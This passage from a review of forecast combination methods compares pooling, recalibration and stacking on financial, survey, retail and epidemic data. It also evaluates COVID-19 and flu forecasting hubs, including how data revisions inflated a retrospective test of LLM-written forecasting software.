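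Gneiting and Ranjan's first model, a GARCH model, raises its volatility forecast after large price moves. The second is a moving-average model that carries part of yesterday's forecast error into today's mean but always forecasts a standard deviation of 0.74%. They fitted both models and the combinations to returns from July 1962 to December 1978, then tested them on the 4,298 trading days from then to the end of 1995. Lower log scores are better, and the scores are negative here because daily returns are small numbers with very high densities.

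| Forecast | PIT variance, test | Log score, training | Log score, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GARCH | 0.081 | −3.606 | −3.458 |
| Moving average | 0.078 | −3.492 | −3.247 |
| Linear pool | 0.079 | −3.612 | −3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.083 | −3.614 | −3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | −3.614 | −3.470 |
| One model with both features | – | −3.638 | −3.473 |

The moving-average model scored 0.21 worse per day than GARCH in the test, yet it had a weight of 0.18 in the linear pool, and the pool beat GARCH by 0.011. Much of the model's poor average comes from a few days on which it scored very badly. On 19 October 1987 the index fell by about 20%, which is nearly 30 of the model's standard deviations. By a rough calculation, that day accounts for almost half of the gap between the two models over 17 years.

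The pool scores only slightly worse than GARCH on such days, because its density is always at least 0.82 times that of GARCH, so the difference can never exceed 0.20. The pool scores better on quiet days that follow turbulent ones, when the GARCH forecast is still too wide. For example, if GARCH forecasts a standard deviation of 1.5% and the return is close to zero, the pool scores about 0.15 better.

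The last row of the table is a single model with changing volatility and a moving average, so it combines the information behind the two forecasts rather than the forecasts. It beat GARCH by 0.015 in the test period, and the linear pool achieved about three-quarters of that gain. In the training period it beat GARCH by 0.032, but the pool achieved only a fifth of that gain. The loss from pooling instead of using a joint model can therefore vary a lot, even for the same two components.

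### Surveys of professional forecasters

Macroeconomists have far fewer outcomes. The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999, so there had been little more than 50 rounds when Genre, Kenny and colleagues published *Combining expert forecasts* in 2013. They tried to beat the simple average of these forecasts with trimmed means, principal components, performance-based weights, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage.

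In a test that simulated real-time forecasting, only a few of these methods beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. The evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation, but Genre and colleagues still saw no reason to replace the simple average as the survey's headline figure. With so many methods tested on one short record, some would beat the average by luck.

The result roughly matches the theory. Under the approximation given earlier, estimating least-squares weights for ten forecasters from 50 outcomes raises the error variance by about 18%. The best weights would have to offset this increase before estimating them improved the combined forecast.

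Results for density forecasts are similar to those for point forecasts. Wu and Griffin summarize the penalized density mixtures in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* as showing that a simple average of a small, well-chosen group of forecasters did at least as well as more complex weighting schemes. Leaving out poor forecasters may therefore matter more than fine-tuning the weights of the rest.

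### Recalibration that changes over time

Wu and Griffin recalibrate the pool without changing its weights, as the beta-transformed pool does, but they update the correction after every outcome. The correction is either a beta CDF or a spline, which is more flexible.

Each update moves the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. For a beta correction that starts at α = β = 1, the changes are proportional to 1 + log u for α and 1 + log(1 − u) for β, where u is the latest PIT value. An outcome at the pool's median (u = 0.5) gives 0.31 for both, so both parameters rise and the next forecast is narrower. An outcome at the 95% quantile gives 0.95 for α and −2.00 for β, so α rises, β falls and probability moves towards higher values.

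One outcome is weak evidence, and the best speed for adapting the correction isn't known in advance, so Wu and Griffin run five versions at once, from one that never changes to one that adapts rapidly. They give more weight to the versions with better recent log scores. They also test an extended method in which a small neural network uses the current forecast's width, skewness and tails to make a first correction before the outcome arrives.

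They compared these methods in seven simulated settings with a fixed correction that was re-estimated at intervals from all past data. Without the neural network, the adaptive correction did worse than the fixed one in six of the settings. Where the miscalibration was constant, the adaptive correction mostly added noise. In two other settings the miscalibration drifted, and the adaptive correction always lagged slightly behind the drift.

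The exception was a pool that was too wide for long spells and too narrow for others. Its PIT histogram was almost flat because the two errors nearly cancelled, so the fixed beta correction improved the log score by only 0.025 per period. The adaptive correction improved it by 0.116, and adding the neural network raised the gain to 0.143.

The first real test used monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020, with a pool of 32 models. The pool was already close to calibrated for most currencies. No correction significantly improved its log score for any of them, and several corrections made it significantly worse.

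Wu and Griffin also tried Bayesian predictive synthesis, a combination method that models the components' biases itself. Its intervals appeared too wide. Adaptive beta corrections significantly improved its log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 per month.

The second test combined four models of quarterly US inflation. The full evaluation covers at most 150 quarters, and a comparison with Bayesian predictive synthesis covers 100. The table leaves out the versions with a neural network. Lower scores are better.

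| Correction | Log score, full period | 95% interval score, full period | Log score, 100 quarters | 95% interval score, 100 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.166 | 1.456 | 0.030 | 1.173 |
| Fixed beta | 0.134 | 1.398 | 0.098 | 1.280 |
| Adaptive beta | 0.140 | 1.331 | 0.015 | 1.084 |
| Fixed spline | 0.211 | 1.375 | 0.163 | 1.210 |
| Adaptive spline | 0.153 | 1.420 | 0.023 | 1.153 |

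The uncorrected pool tended to forecast too much inflation, and over the full period it failed three of four tests for a uniform PIT distribution. With any of the corrections it passed all four, but none changed the log score significantly. Over the shorter period, both fixed corrections made the forecasts worse. The spline has 13 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from so few quarters.

The adaptive beta correction has the best record in the table. It improved the 95% interval score significantly in both periods, by 9% and 8%. This gain is useful for a central bank that publishes intervals, but it comes from one series and the two periods overlap.

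### Stacking across 50 data sets

In the broadest comparison of combination methods, *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) tested 33 methods on 50 data sets with about 90,000 series and 110 million observations. The data include electricity use, road traffic, retail sales, economic indicators and disease counts. The 11 component models range from simple statistical methods to neural networks, including one pretrained on many other time series.

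The system has three layers. The first contains the component models. The second contains 14 stackers, each of which combines the components' quantiles differently. The third combines the stackers' forecasts into one.

Each layer has to learn from forecasts of data that the layer below has not seen. If the task is to forecast the next 24 hours, the procedure is:

1. Set aside the last 24 hours of each series as the test, and mark the five 24-hour windows before it as validation windows.
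2. For each validation window, fit the component models to the data before it and forecast the window.
3. Fit the stackers to the forecasts and outcomes from the first four windows, then use them to forecast the fifth.
4. Use those forecasts and the outcomes in the fifth window to choose the third layer's weights.
5. Refit the stackers on all five windows and issue the test forecast.

The third layer uses greedy selection. It starts with no stackers and, at each of 100 steps, adds the one that most improves the average forecast. It can add the same stacker more than once, and each stacker's final weight is its share of the additions.

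The measure of accuracy is the scaled quantile loss, which is the WIS for the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, divided by the typical change in the series from one season to the next. This loss gives little information about the tails. The table compares the best method of each type with the quantile-wise median of the components. The training times exclude those of the component models.

| Method | Loss relative to the median | Data sets where it was best | Typical training time |
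| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile-wise median | 1.000 | 3 | 1 second |
| Single model with the best validation score | 1.001 | 9 | 2 seconds |
| Weights based on each model's validation score | 0.963 | 3 | 2 seconds |
| Greedy selection of models | 0.952 | 4 | 11 seconds |
| Linear stacker | 0.947 | 3 | 11 seconds |
| Nonlinear stacker | 1.011 | 4 | 27 seconds |
| Single stacker with the best validation score | 0.973 | 1 | 8 minutes |
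| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 12 minutes |

Multi-layer stacking reduced the loss by 5.5% relative to the median and by 5.6% relative to the selected single model, which a forecaster could have chosen in practice because the selection used only validation data. Multi-layer stacking was best on 20 of the 50 data sets, and selecting a single model was best on nine.

Most of the gain came from the second layer. The linear stacker, a weighted quantile average with separate weights at each level, was only 0.2% behind multi-layer stacking on average and took a small fraction of the time. The third layer helped more when Bosch and colleagues removed the five best component models. Multi-layer stacking then beat the median by 5.3% and the linear stacker beat it by 2.2%, while the selected single model was 5.8% worse.

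Multi-layer stacking usually came first or second on the 39 data sets where most methods were within 20% of the best one. It tended to do poorly on the other 11, where the stackers differed greatly in accuracy, perhaps because one validation window is too little data for choosing the third layer's weights.

If estimation error explains the forecast combination puzzle, as is usually thought, learned weights should win here, although Bosch and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the puzzle. The best linear stacker has 99 weights, one for each of 11 models at nine levels, and all the series in a data set share them. In the largest data set, the validation windows contain 32,436 series × 18 months × 5 windows, or about 2.9 million outcomes. The smallest data set has 960. Outcomes from the same window are related, so they carry less information than the same number of independent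 outcomes would, but still far more than 50 survey rounds provide.

The 11 components also differ more than professional forecasters usually do, so there is more to gain from unequal weights. One of them just repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.

The study tests each series on only one stretch of time and uses only one random seed. It combines only quantiles, so it can't show how a linear pool would have done. It also uses the test results to pick the best method of each type, which probably makes the linear stacker look slightly better than it is, since there were 18 linear methods to choose from.

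### Forecast accuracy and inventory costs

Retailers use forecasts to decide how much to stock. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose the weights of a linear pool to account for both accuracy and inventory costs.

In their set-up, holding an unsold item costs 1 and each missing item costs 4, 9 or 19. The cheapest policy is to stock up to the 80%, 90% or 95% quantile of demand. If the shortage cost is 4, stocking 10 items costs 3 when customers want 7, and 12 when they want 13. Both costs are five times the quantile loss at the 80% level. Minimizing inventory cost is therefore the same as minimizing quantile loss at one level, whereas minimizing the CRPS means minimizing the average quantile loss over all levels. The two aims conflict only when the weights that suit one quantile don't suit the rest of the distribution.

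The first test used daily sales of 28,903 product and store combinations at Walmart. About 60% of the values in the full data set are zero. Wang and colleagues combined a Poisson model, a negative binomial model and two methods that resample past demand. They estimated the weights from 56 days and tested them on the next 28.

They compared weights chosen for accuracy alone, for cost alone and for several objectives together. In the last case, a genetic algorithm searches for sets of weights where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The method then rescales the objectives and picks the set closest to the ideal point, where every objective is at its minimum. They measured accuracy with a version of the CRPS for counts, and lower values are better in every column.

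| Forecast | CRPS for counts, 95% stocking level | Cost, 80% level | Cost, 90% level | Cost, 95% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisson model alone | 1.129 | 64.6 | 93.9 | 129.1 |
| Equal weights | 1.186 | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 |
| Weights for accuracy | 1.161 | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 |
| Weights for cost | 1.751 | 65.2 | 92.3 | 121.6 |
| Weights for accuracy and cost | 1.135 | 65.4 | 92.4 | 122.3 |
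| Weights for accuracy, unsold stock and shortages | 1.123 | 65.8 | 92.5 | 121.9 |

At the 80% level, the Poisson model alone had a lower cost and was more accurate than every combination. At the 95% level, it had the highest cost in the table because it left too many shortages, while the pools with several objectives cost about 2% less than equal weights.

Weights chosen for cost alone gave the lowest cost at the two higher levels but a very poor distribution overall. Adding accuracy as an objective corrected the distribution and barely raised the cost. At the 95% level, the pool with three objectives cost 0.2% more than the cheapest pool and had a 36% better accuracy score. The better accuracy matters if anyone uses the forecast for a second purpose or if the target stocking level changes. The cost rankings changed little when the true shortage cost was up to 20% above or below the assumed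 one.

Wang and colleagues emphasize average ranks across accuracy, cost, unsold stock and shortages, and the pools with several objectives do well on this measure. These ranks count inventory performance three times, since the cost is a weighted sum of unsold stock and shortages. Even so, the Poisson model ranks first at the 80% level.

The second test used monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force spare parts, with only six months of data to estimate the weights and six to test them. Weights chosen for accuracy gave the best accuracy score, 1.54, compared with 1.68 for equal weights and 1.76 for the best single model. But at the 80% level, the pool with these weights cost 18% more than the cheapest single model, which kept almost no spare stock.

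At the 95% level, weights chosen to minimize cost had a higher cost than equal weights, 135.9 against 132.7. Six months contain on average only 0.3 outcomes above a correct 95% quantile, so for most parts, past costs provide almost no information about which weights will prevent shortages. Weights chosen for accuracy had the lowest cost at this level, 132.5, probably because the CRPS evaluates the whole distribution using every outcome.

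## Forecasts issued before the outcome: epidemic forecasting hubs

In the archived tests, the researchers already had the outcomes when they decided what to test and report. Forecasts published before the outcome are stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned them to it. Epidemic forecasting hubs have collected such forecasts every week for years.

### What hindsight adds

Forecasts made in hindsight can also use better data. Hospitals report late and correct their earlier reports, so the latest counts available to a forecaster can change a lot afterwards. A researcher who downloads the data after the season ends gets the corrected counts, and so bases every "forecast" on more accurate data than the teams had at the time.

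Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured how much data revisions can matter. They re-analysed a test from *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), in which a Google system used language models to write forecasting software. After the 2024–25 season had ended, the resulting model forecast that season's COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. Its mean WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 of the combined forecast from CDC's COVID-19 hub. But Google's model used corrected data, while the hub's teams used whatever was available each week.

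Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the last data point before each forecast was later revised. In the table, a relative WIS below 1 means Google's model beat the hub's combined forecast.

| Later change in the last data point | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
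| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two forecasts were equally accurate where the data hardly changed. The nine state-weeks with the largest absolute revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the reported improvement.

Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain virtually all of the 11%. The table doesn't quite prove this, because places with large revisions may differ in other ways, and Google's model was also ahead where the revisions were only 1% to 5%. Rerunning the model on the data available each week, before revision, would be a more direct test. Still, the model's advantage was largest where the revisions were largest, which is a good reason to distrust it.

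This problem hardly affects the tests on electricity prices, because auction prices are not revised later, but it does affect macroeconomic forecasts, because statistical agencies revise many of their figures.

A real-time record shows how a method performed only on the events that happened. Teams also often change their models while forecasting, so a single record may cover several versions of a model.

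### How a hub works

A hub sets the targets, the format and the deadline, and each team uses whatever method it likes. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, describe the weekly routine of the European COVID-19 hub:

1. The data for the latest week became available on Sunday.
2. Within two days, teams submitted up to 23 quantiles for each target they wanted to forecast. The targets were weekly cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead.
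3. Software checked the submissions, for example to make sure that the quantiles rose with the probability level.
4. The organisers combined all complete forecasts with equal weights at each quantile level. They published up to 256 combined forecasts a week, alongside the individual ones.

The US COVID-19 hub worked in much the same way. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, report that the number of models rose from four in spring 2020 to an average of 41 a week in 2021. Teams made or updated about 6% of the evaluated submissions more than 24 hours after the deadline, but they stated that they were correcting coding errors and had used no newer data.

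Both hubs began with quantile averaging and later switched to the quantile-wise median, the US hub in July 2020 and the European hub in July 2021. The European organisers had noticed that a few anomalous forecasts made the average's intervals extremely wide, which the median largely avoids. When they later recomputed the year's combined forecasts with both methods, the average scored 1.81 relative to the baseline (lower is better) for deaths one week ahead, while the median scored 0.61. For cases one week ahead, the average was slightly better, at 0.61 against 0.64.

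The organisers learned from their early forecasts but didn't replace them, so the published record includes the weeks in which quantile averaging did badly.

### Comparing teams that miss weeks

Teams join late, take holidays and skip difficult places, so their plain average scores aren't comparable. Hubs deal with this by using the pairwise version of the relative WIS. If θᵢⱼ is the ratio of model i's mean WIS to model j's on the forecasts that both made, the overall skill of model i among M models, counting its ratio of 1 with itself, is

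θᵢ = (θᵢ₁ × θᵢ₂ × … × θᵢ_M)^(1/M)

Dividing θᵢ by the baseline model's θ gives the relative WIS. If every model has submitted every forecast, this equals the model's mean score divided by the baseline's.

Suppose there are three models and two weeks, and Model B skips the hard week:

| Model | WIS, easy week | WIS, hard week | Plain average | Relative WIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 20 | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |
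| Model A | 16 | 60 | 38 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 18 | – | 18 | 0.83 |

Model B has by far the best plain average score, even though Model A scored better in the only week that both forecast. The pairwise method ranks Model A first.

The correction is only partial. Compared directly with the baseline, Model B scores 18/20, or 0.90. Comparing it through Model A gives 0.71, because Model B was 12.5% worse than Model A, which scored 0.63 against the baseline over both weeks. The relative WIS of 0.83 lies between these two values. In effect, the method assumes that Model B would have done nearly as well as Model A in the hard week. If Model B would have done much worse, skipping that week still improved its score.

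Evaluators exclude models that are missing too many forecasts. Cramer and colleagues required eligible forecasts for at least 60% of weeks, and the CDC now requires forecasts for at least 75% of the targets.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the hub's combined forecast and a baseline whose median was the latest week's count. The scores below cover the 50 states and horizons of one to four weeks. The row for the other models gives their median in each column.

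| Forecast | Relative WIS against the baseline | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Median of the other 26 models | 0.89 | 40% | 78% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

(The 26 include UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm.)

The combined forecast had the best score, about 3% better than the best single model and about 31% better than a typical model. Cramer and colleagues caution that rigorous comparisons are difficult because forecast errors are correlated across weeks and places, so the 3% lead could easily be due to chance.

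The typical model was badly overconfident, with 95% intervals that missed 22% of outcomes instead of 5%. The combined forecast's intervals missed 10%, although it was a quantile-wise median, which doesn't widen when the models disagree as a linear pool does. Its coverage was probably better mostly because its intervals were better centred, since its point forecasts also had much smaller errors than the typical model's.

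The combined forecast was seldom the best for a given target, but it was also seldom bad. Cramer and colleagues converted each model's rank r among n models into a score of 1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best forecast and 0 for the worst. Only the combined forecast was in the top half for more than 75% of its targets. Yet it came first less often than any other model, which makes sense because it was a median and so stayed near the middle of the group.

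It was also the only model to beat the baseline in every location, with a relative WIS from 0.4 in New York to 0.9 in Vermont. However, 15 of 26 other models beat its least accurate four-week-ahead forecasts, which were for early December 2020.

The most accurate model changed between the four phases of the pandemic that Cramer and colleagues studied, but UMass-MechBayes was in the top three in three of them. A health agency that had chosen it early, instead of combining models, would have lost little accuracy. In spring 2020, though, no model had a record that could have justified the choice.

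### Cases and deaths in Europe

The European evaluation covers 52 weeks from March 2021 and compares 29 models with the combined forecast. Sherratt and colleagues scored each model separately for each country, horizon and outcome. The combined forecast beat 83% of the 886 scores for cases and 91% of the 763 scores for deaths. Its median relative WIS against the baseline was 0.71, compared with 1.04 for the individual models, so a typical model did slightly worse than the baseline, which assumes no change.

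Over horizons of one to four weeks, the combined forecast beat every available model in only three of 32 countries for cases and eight for deaths. In most countries, at least one model did better, but nobody could be sure in advance which one.

The combined forecast's advantage for cases shrank quickly at longer horizons. Its median relative WIS worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, and its intervals became more overconfident. For deaths, the median worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. One infection typically leads to the next in less than a week, so a four-week case forecast depends on several rounds of infections that haven't happened yet. Deaths follow infections after a long and variable delay, so many of the deaths in the next few weeks will come from infections that have already occurred.

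These scores leave out some of the hardest weeks because Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts made around any data point that later changed by more than 5%. That makes the comparison cleaner, but a health agency can't skip the weeks when its data are bad. The evaluation also includes no formal significance tests.

### Three models instead of forty

A small consortium under contract to the government produced Australia's combined COVID-19 forecast. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases from July 2020 to December 2022. Four teams took part at various times, and the combined forecast used three models on average.

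Each model supplied 2,000 simulated paths of daily cases for the next 28 days. The consortium sampled equally from the teams, so the combined forecast was a linear pool. If a team submitted two versions of its model, the versions shared that team's weight, which prevented the double counting that can occur when every submission has equal weight. Each week the members reviewed one another's forecasts and left out models that looked unreliable.

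Forecasters can use whole paths to answer questions they can't answer with separate quantile forecasts for each day, because daily quantiles don't specify how one day's cases relate to the next. In September 2020, for example, the state of Victoria planned to ease restrictions once its 14-day average of cases fell below certain thresholds. The consortium could calculate the share of paths that met each threshold by a given date.

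Moss and colleagues ranked the forecasts for every day with at least one reported case. The pool rarely came first, but it was in the top two 66.7% of the time and in the top three 98.7% of the time. Only the three models and the pool were ranked, and the pool can't come last because its CRPS is never worse than its components' average, so a place in the top three was almost guaranteed. A forecast equally likely to come first, second or third would also be in the top two 66.7% of the time.

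The skill scores are more informative. They measure how much each model improved on the pool's CRPS, as a fraction of that CRPS. Monash University's autoregressive model had a median of 0.002, so it performed about as well as the pool. The other three models did worse, with medians of −0.07, −0.14 and −0.19.

Almost half of the days in the record had no cases. During long spells of such days, the three models that simulate transmission did far better than the pool, with median skill scores of 0.75 to 0.97. If one component gives substantial probability to new cases, a linear pool must also give them some probability. Leaving days without cases out of the ranking makes the pool look better than it would over the whole period.

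Model rankings can also reverse quickly. Before Victoria's peak in August 2020, the University of Melbourne's model greatly overestimated the coming cases and scored 37% worse than the pool on average. After the peak it scored 31% better. Reducing its weight because of the earlier errors would have limited its influence just as it began to outperform the pool.

### Ten years of flu forecasts

FluSight has a much longer record than the COVID-19 hubs. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers forecasts of flu-like illness for six seasons, from 2014–15 to 2019–20, and forecasts of hospital admissions for four seasons, from 2021–22 to 2024–25. The two periods have different targets and scores, so their skill values aren't directly comparable.

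The FluSight ensemble has usually ranked near the top, but not first. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), it was the second most accurate model in 2021–22 and the fifth in 2022–23. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, compared with 12 of 18 in 2022–23.

In 2025–26, 34 teams contributed 53 models, of which 39 submitted enough forecasts for CDC to rank them. The FluSight ensemble came 7th and was one of 12 models that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Its ranks of 2nd, 5th and 7th are not directly comparable because the number of competitors changed a great deal; 7th of 39 is relatively better than 5th of 18.

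Some of those competitors are combined forecasts too. Google's entry ranked first, according to Shamsi (2026) in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists the entry as Google_SAI-FluEns, with "Ens" indicating that it combines models. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes and improves many forecasting programs, and how several of the resulting models are combined into the final forecast.

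Bracher and Funk note that this differs from the system in the retrospective COVID-19 test, which selected a single model. They report that the new version ranked first in real time for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. Ranking first for three diseases is harder to attribute to luck than doing so for one, and this time the forecasts were made without access to later data revisions.

The FluSight ensemble therefore ranked below at least one other combined forecast, so the six entries ahead of it were not all single models. The result doesn't show how much of Google's success came from combining models and how much from having better ones. Google could choose which models to combine, whereas a hub usually accepts almost everyone.

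Teams often submit entries to FluSight that already combine several forecasts. CDC's list includes an entry from Columbia University and two from Georgia Tech with "ensemble" in their names. California's health department combines several time series models, according to the Reich Lab Forecast Repository's *CADPH-FluCAT_Ensemble* page. It submitted too few forecasts in 2025–26 for CDC to rank it. *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) reports that in 2022 one team fed forecasts from many versions of a single epidemic model into a random forest and beat the FluSight ensemble in real time.

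A model labeled an ensemble can still forecast poorly, however. In the US COVID-19 evaluation, the entry epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the worst relative WIS, 3.17. Its coverage was better than that of most models, so a small number of very bad forecasts probably made its average score so poor.

In recent results from Germany, the combined forecast also had a smaller advantage than in the early COVID-19 hubs. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a real-time system with eight models for two measures of respiratory illness: visits to general practitioners and severe cases in hospital. The combined forecast was among the best but did not consistently beat the individual models. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks. The advantage may be smaller partly because good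 models have less overconfidence for a combination to correct, but one season with eight models can't establish that.

### When the trend turns

Forecasts matter most to hospitals when an epidemic is about to grow or peak, and combined forecasts have repeatedly performed poorly then. In the US COVID-19 waves, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the combined forecast's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes.

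Flu forecasts in 2025–26 followed the same pattern. US flu admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The FluSight ensemble's intervals missed both the late-December rise and the mid-January fall. In Germany, many models forecast peaks that were too flat and too early. For severe cases, for example, the forecast peak was in late January instead of mid-February.

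Australia's combined forecast had its worst coverage during the first Omicron wave, BA.1, in early 2022. It was overconfident, first too low and then too high, and it placed the peaks about two weeks later than they occurred. Moss and colleagues give several likely reasons: the models overestimated how well vaccines protected against Omicron, the share of infections reported as cases changed rapidly, and people mixed less during the school holidays.

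Combining models does little to correct errors like these because the models share them. A linear pool gains from disagreement among its models, but models that all miss the same surge don't disagree much about it. If every model's 97.5% quantile is too low, the average and median of those quantiles will also be too low.

In mid-June 2022, Australian case counts were falling and the consortium's latest forecasts predicted a continued decline. Genomic data from New South Wales then showed that the BA.5 variant was spreading faster than its predecessors. The teams added this advantage to their transmission models, and the next forecasts predicted a rise, although reported cases showed no such trend. Cases began to rise later that month and peaked in July. If the earlier forecasts all predicted a decline, no reweighting of them could have produced a forecast of the rise, but one success doesn't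 establish how often adding such data would help.

Evaluating forecasts only around turning points has a similar problem to evaluating them only during electricity price spikes. A model that predicts a surge every week will look excellent just before a surge. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend assessing overall accuracy as well as performance at important moments.

### Crowds of people

Human forecasts can also be combined. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2023), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues asked volunteers for weekly forecasts of UK cases and deaths between May and August 2021. The researchers submitted the quantile-wise median of these forecasts to the European hub, so it had the same deadlines and scoring as the models' forecasts.

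Participants could specify a distribution for cases and deaths directly or forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. A simulation then converted the reproduction number forecasts into forecasts of cases and deaths. The two approaches did about equally well for cases, but the direct forecasts were better for deaths.

Overall, the crowd performed about as well as the hub's combined forecast. This is encouraging for places with few modellers, but the study covered only one country for about three months, and the comparison was sensitive to details of the scoring.

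## Experiments that rebuild combined epidemic forecasts from stored submissions

A hub's real-time record covers only the combination rule it used at the time. To test other rules, researchers take the quantiles that teams submitted each week and recombine them. Every version draws on the same stored forecasts, so differences in score come from the rule or from the choice of models. Teams submitted before anyone knew the outcomes, so hindsight can't have improved the individual forecasts.

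Hindsight can still improve the combination, because researchers decide which rules to test after the outcomes are known. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, note that weights based on revised counts can also have a substantial advantage over any that a hub could have calculated at the time. They therefore scored past forecasts against the counts available each week. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, instead refitted ten models to final case counts, which is a weaker test. Simple averages still performed well compared with adaptive weights in several settings.

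### Weights from recent flu scores

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, rebuilt FluSight's combined forecasts of hospital admissions for three seasons. They compared the equally weighted quantile-wise median, which FluSight uses, with six "trained" versions, whose weights depend on recent scores. If rᵢ is model i's relative WIS against the baseline over the training window, its weight is

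wᵢ = exp(−θrᵢ) / Σ exp(−θrⱼ)

Setting θ = 0 gives equal weights, and a larger θ gives more weight to models with better scores. Each week, a search picks the θ that would have given the combined forecast the best WIS over the training window. If five models have relative WIS values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, their weights range from 0.29 for the best model to 0.13 for the worst with θ = 2, and from 0.43 to 0.06 with θ = 5. Frutos and colleagues capped each model's weight at 0.3, which in this example would keep θ below about 2.3.

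The six versions used training windows of two, four or six weeks, and either a weighted mean or a weighted median of the quantiles. The weighted median is the value at which the cumulative weight reaches one half when the models' quantiles are sorted from lowest to highest. The table shows each version's WIS relative to the untrained median, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Trained version | US, 2022–23 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
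| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

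(The published table lists "Median (2 week)" twice for the US in 2023–24. The accompanying text shows that the row with 0.99 is the two-week mean.)

At least one trained version beat the untrained median in every column. The best version in each column improved the national score by 3%, 9% and 20% in the three seasons, and the state score by 13%, 6% and 4%. But one of six versions will often win by luck, and the best version kept changing. In 2023–24 the best versions were the six-week median for the US and the six-week mean for the states. Using them the next season would have given scores 8% and 4% worse than equal weights. Choosing one of the three trained medians at the start and keeping it would have improved scores by only 1% to 3% on average across the six columns.

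The national means for 2022–23 had scores 2.3 to 3.6 times as bad as the untrained median's, and worse than the baseline's too. The average absolute error of the six-week mean's central forecasts was only 39% larger than the untrained median's. Most of the difference in score must therefore have come from the rest of the distribution, probably because a model with extremely wide intervals had substantial weight. The weight cap of 0.3 did not prevent this, because 30% of an extremely large value is still enough to distort the mean.

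Training improved coverage in the states more reliably than it improved the score. The untrained median's 95% intervals for the states contained 81.2%, 92.1% and 91.4% of outcomes in the three seasons. All 18 trained results were closer to 95%, at 81.5% to 88.4%, 94.2% to 95.8% and 93.4% to 94.9%. Nationally, every trained version had worse coverage than the untrained median in 2022–23 (71.2% to 78.8%, against 80.8%), but most matched or beat it in the next two seasons. These national figures are rough, because 14 weeks and four horizons give at most 56 forecasts. The 20% improvement in 2024–25 came from a version whose 50% intervals contained 76% of outcomes and were therefore much too wide.

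The trained versions didn't always contain the same models as the FluSight ensemble, because they included only models with a forecast for every week of the training window. Only 4 to 9 models met that condition for the states in 2022–23. Part of the 13% gain may therefore come from leaving models out.

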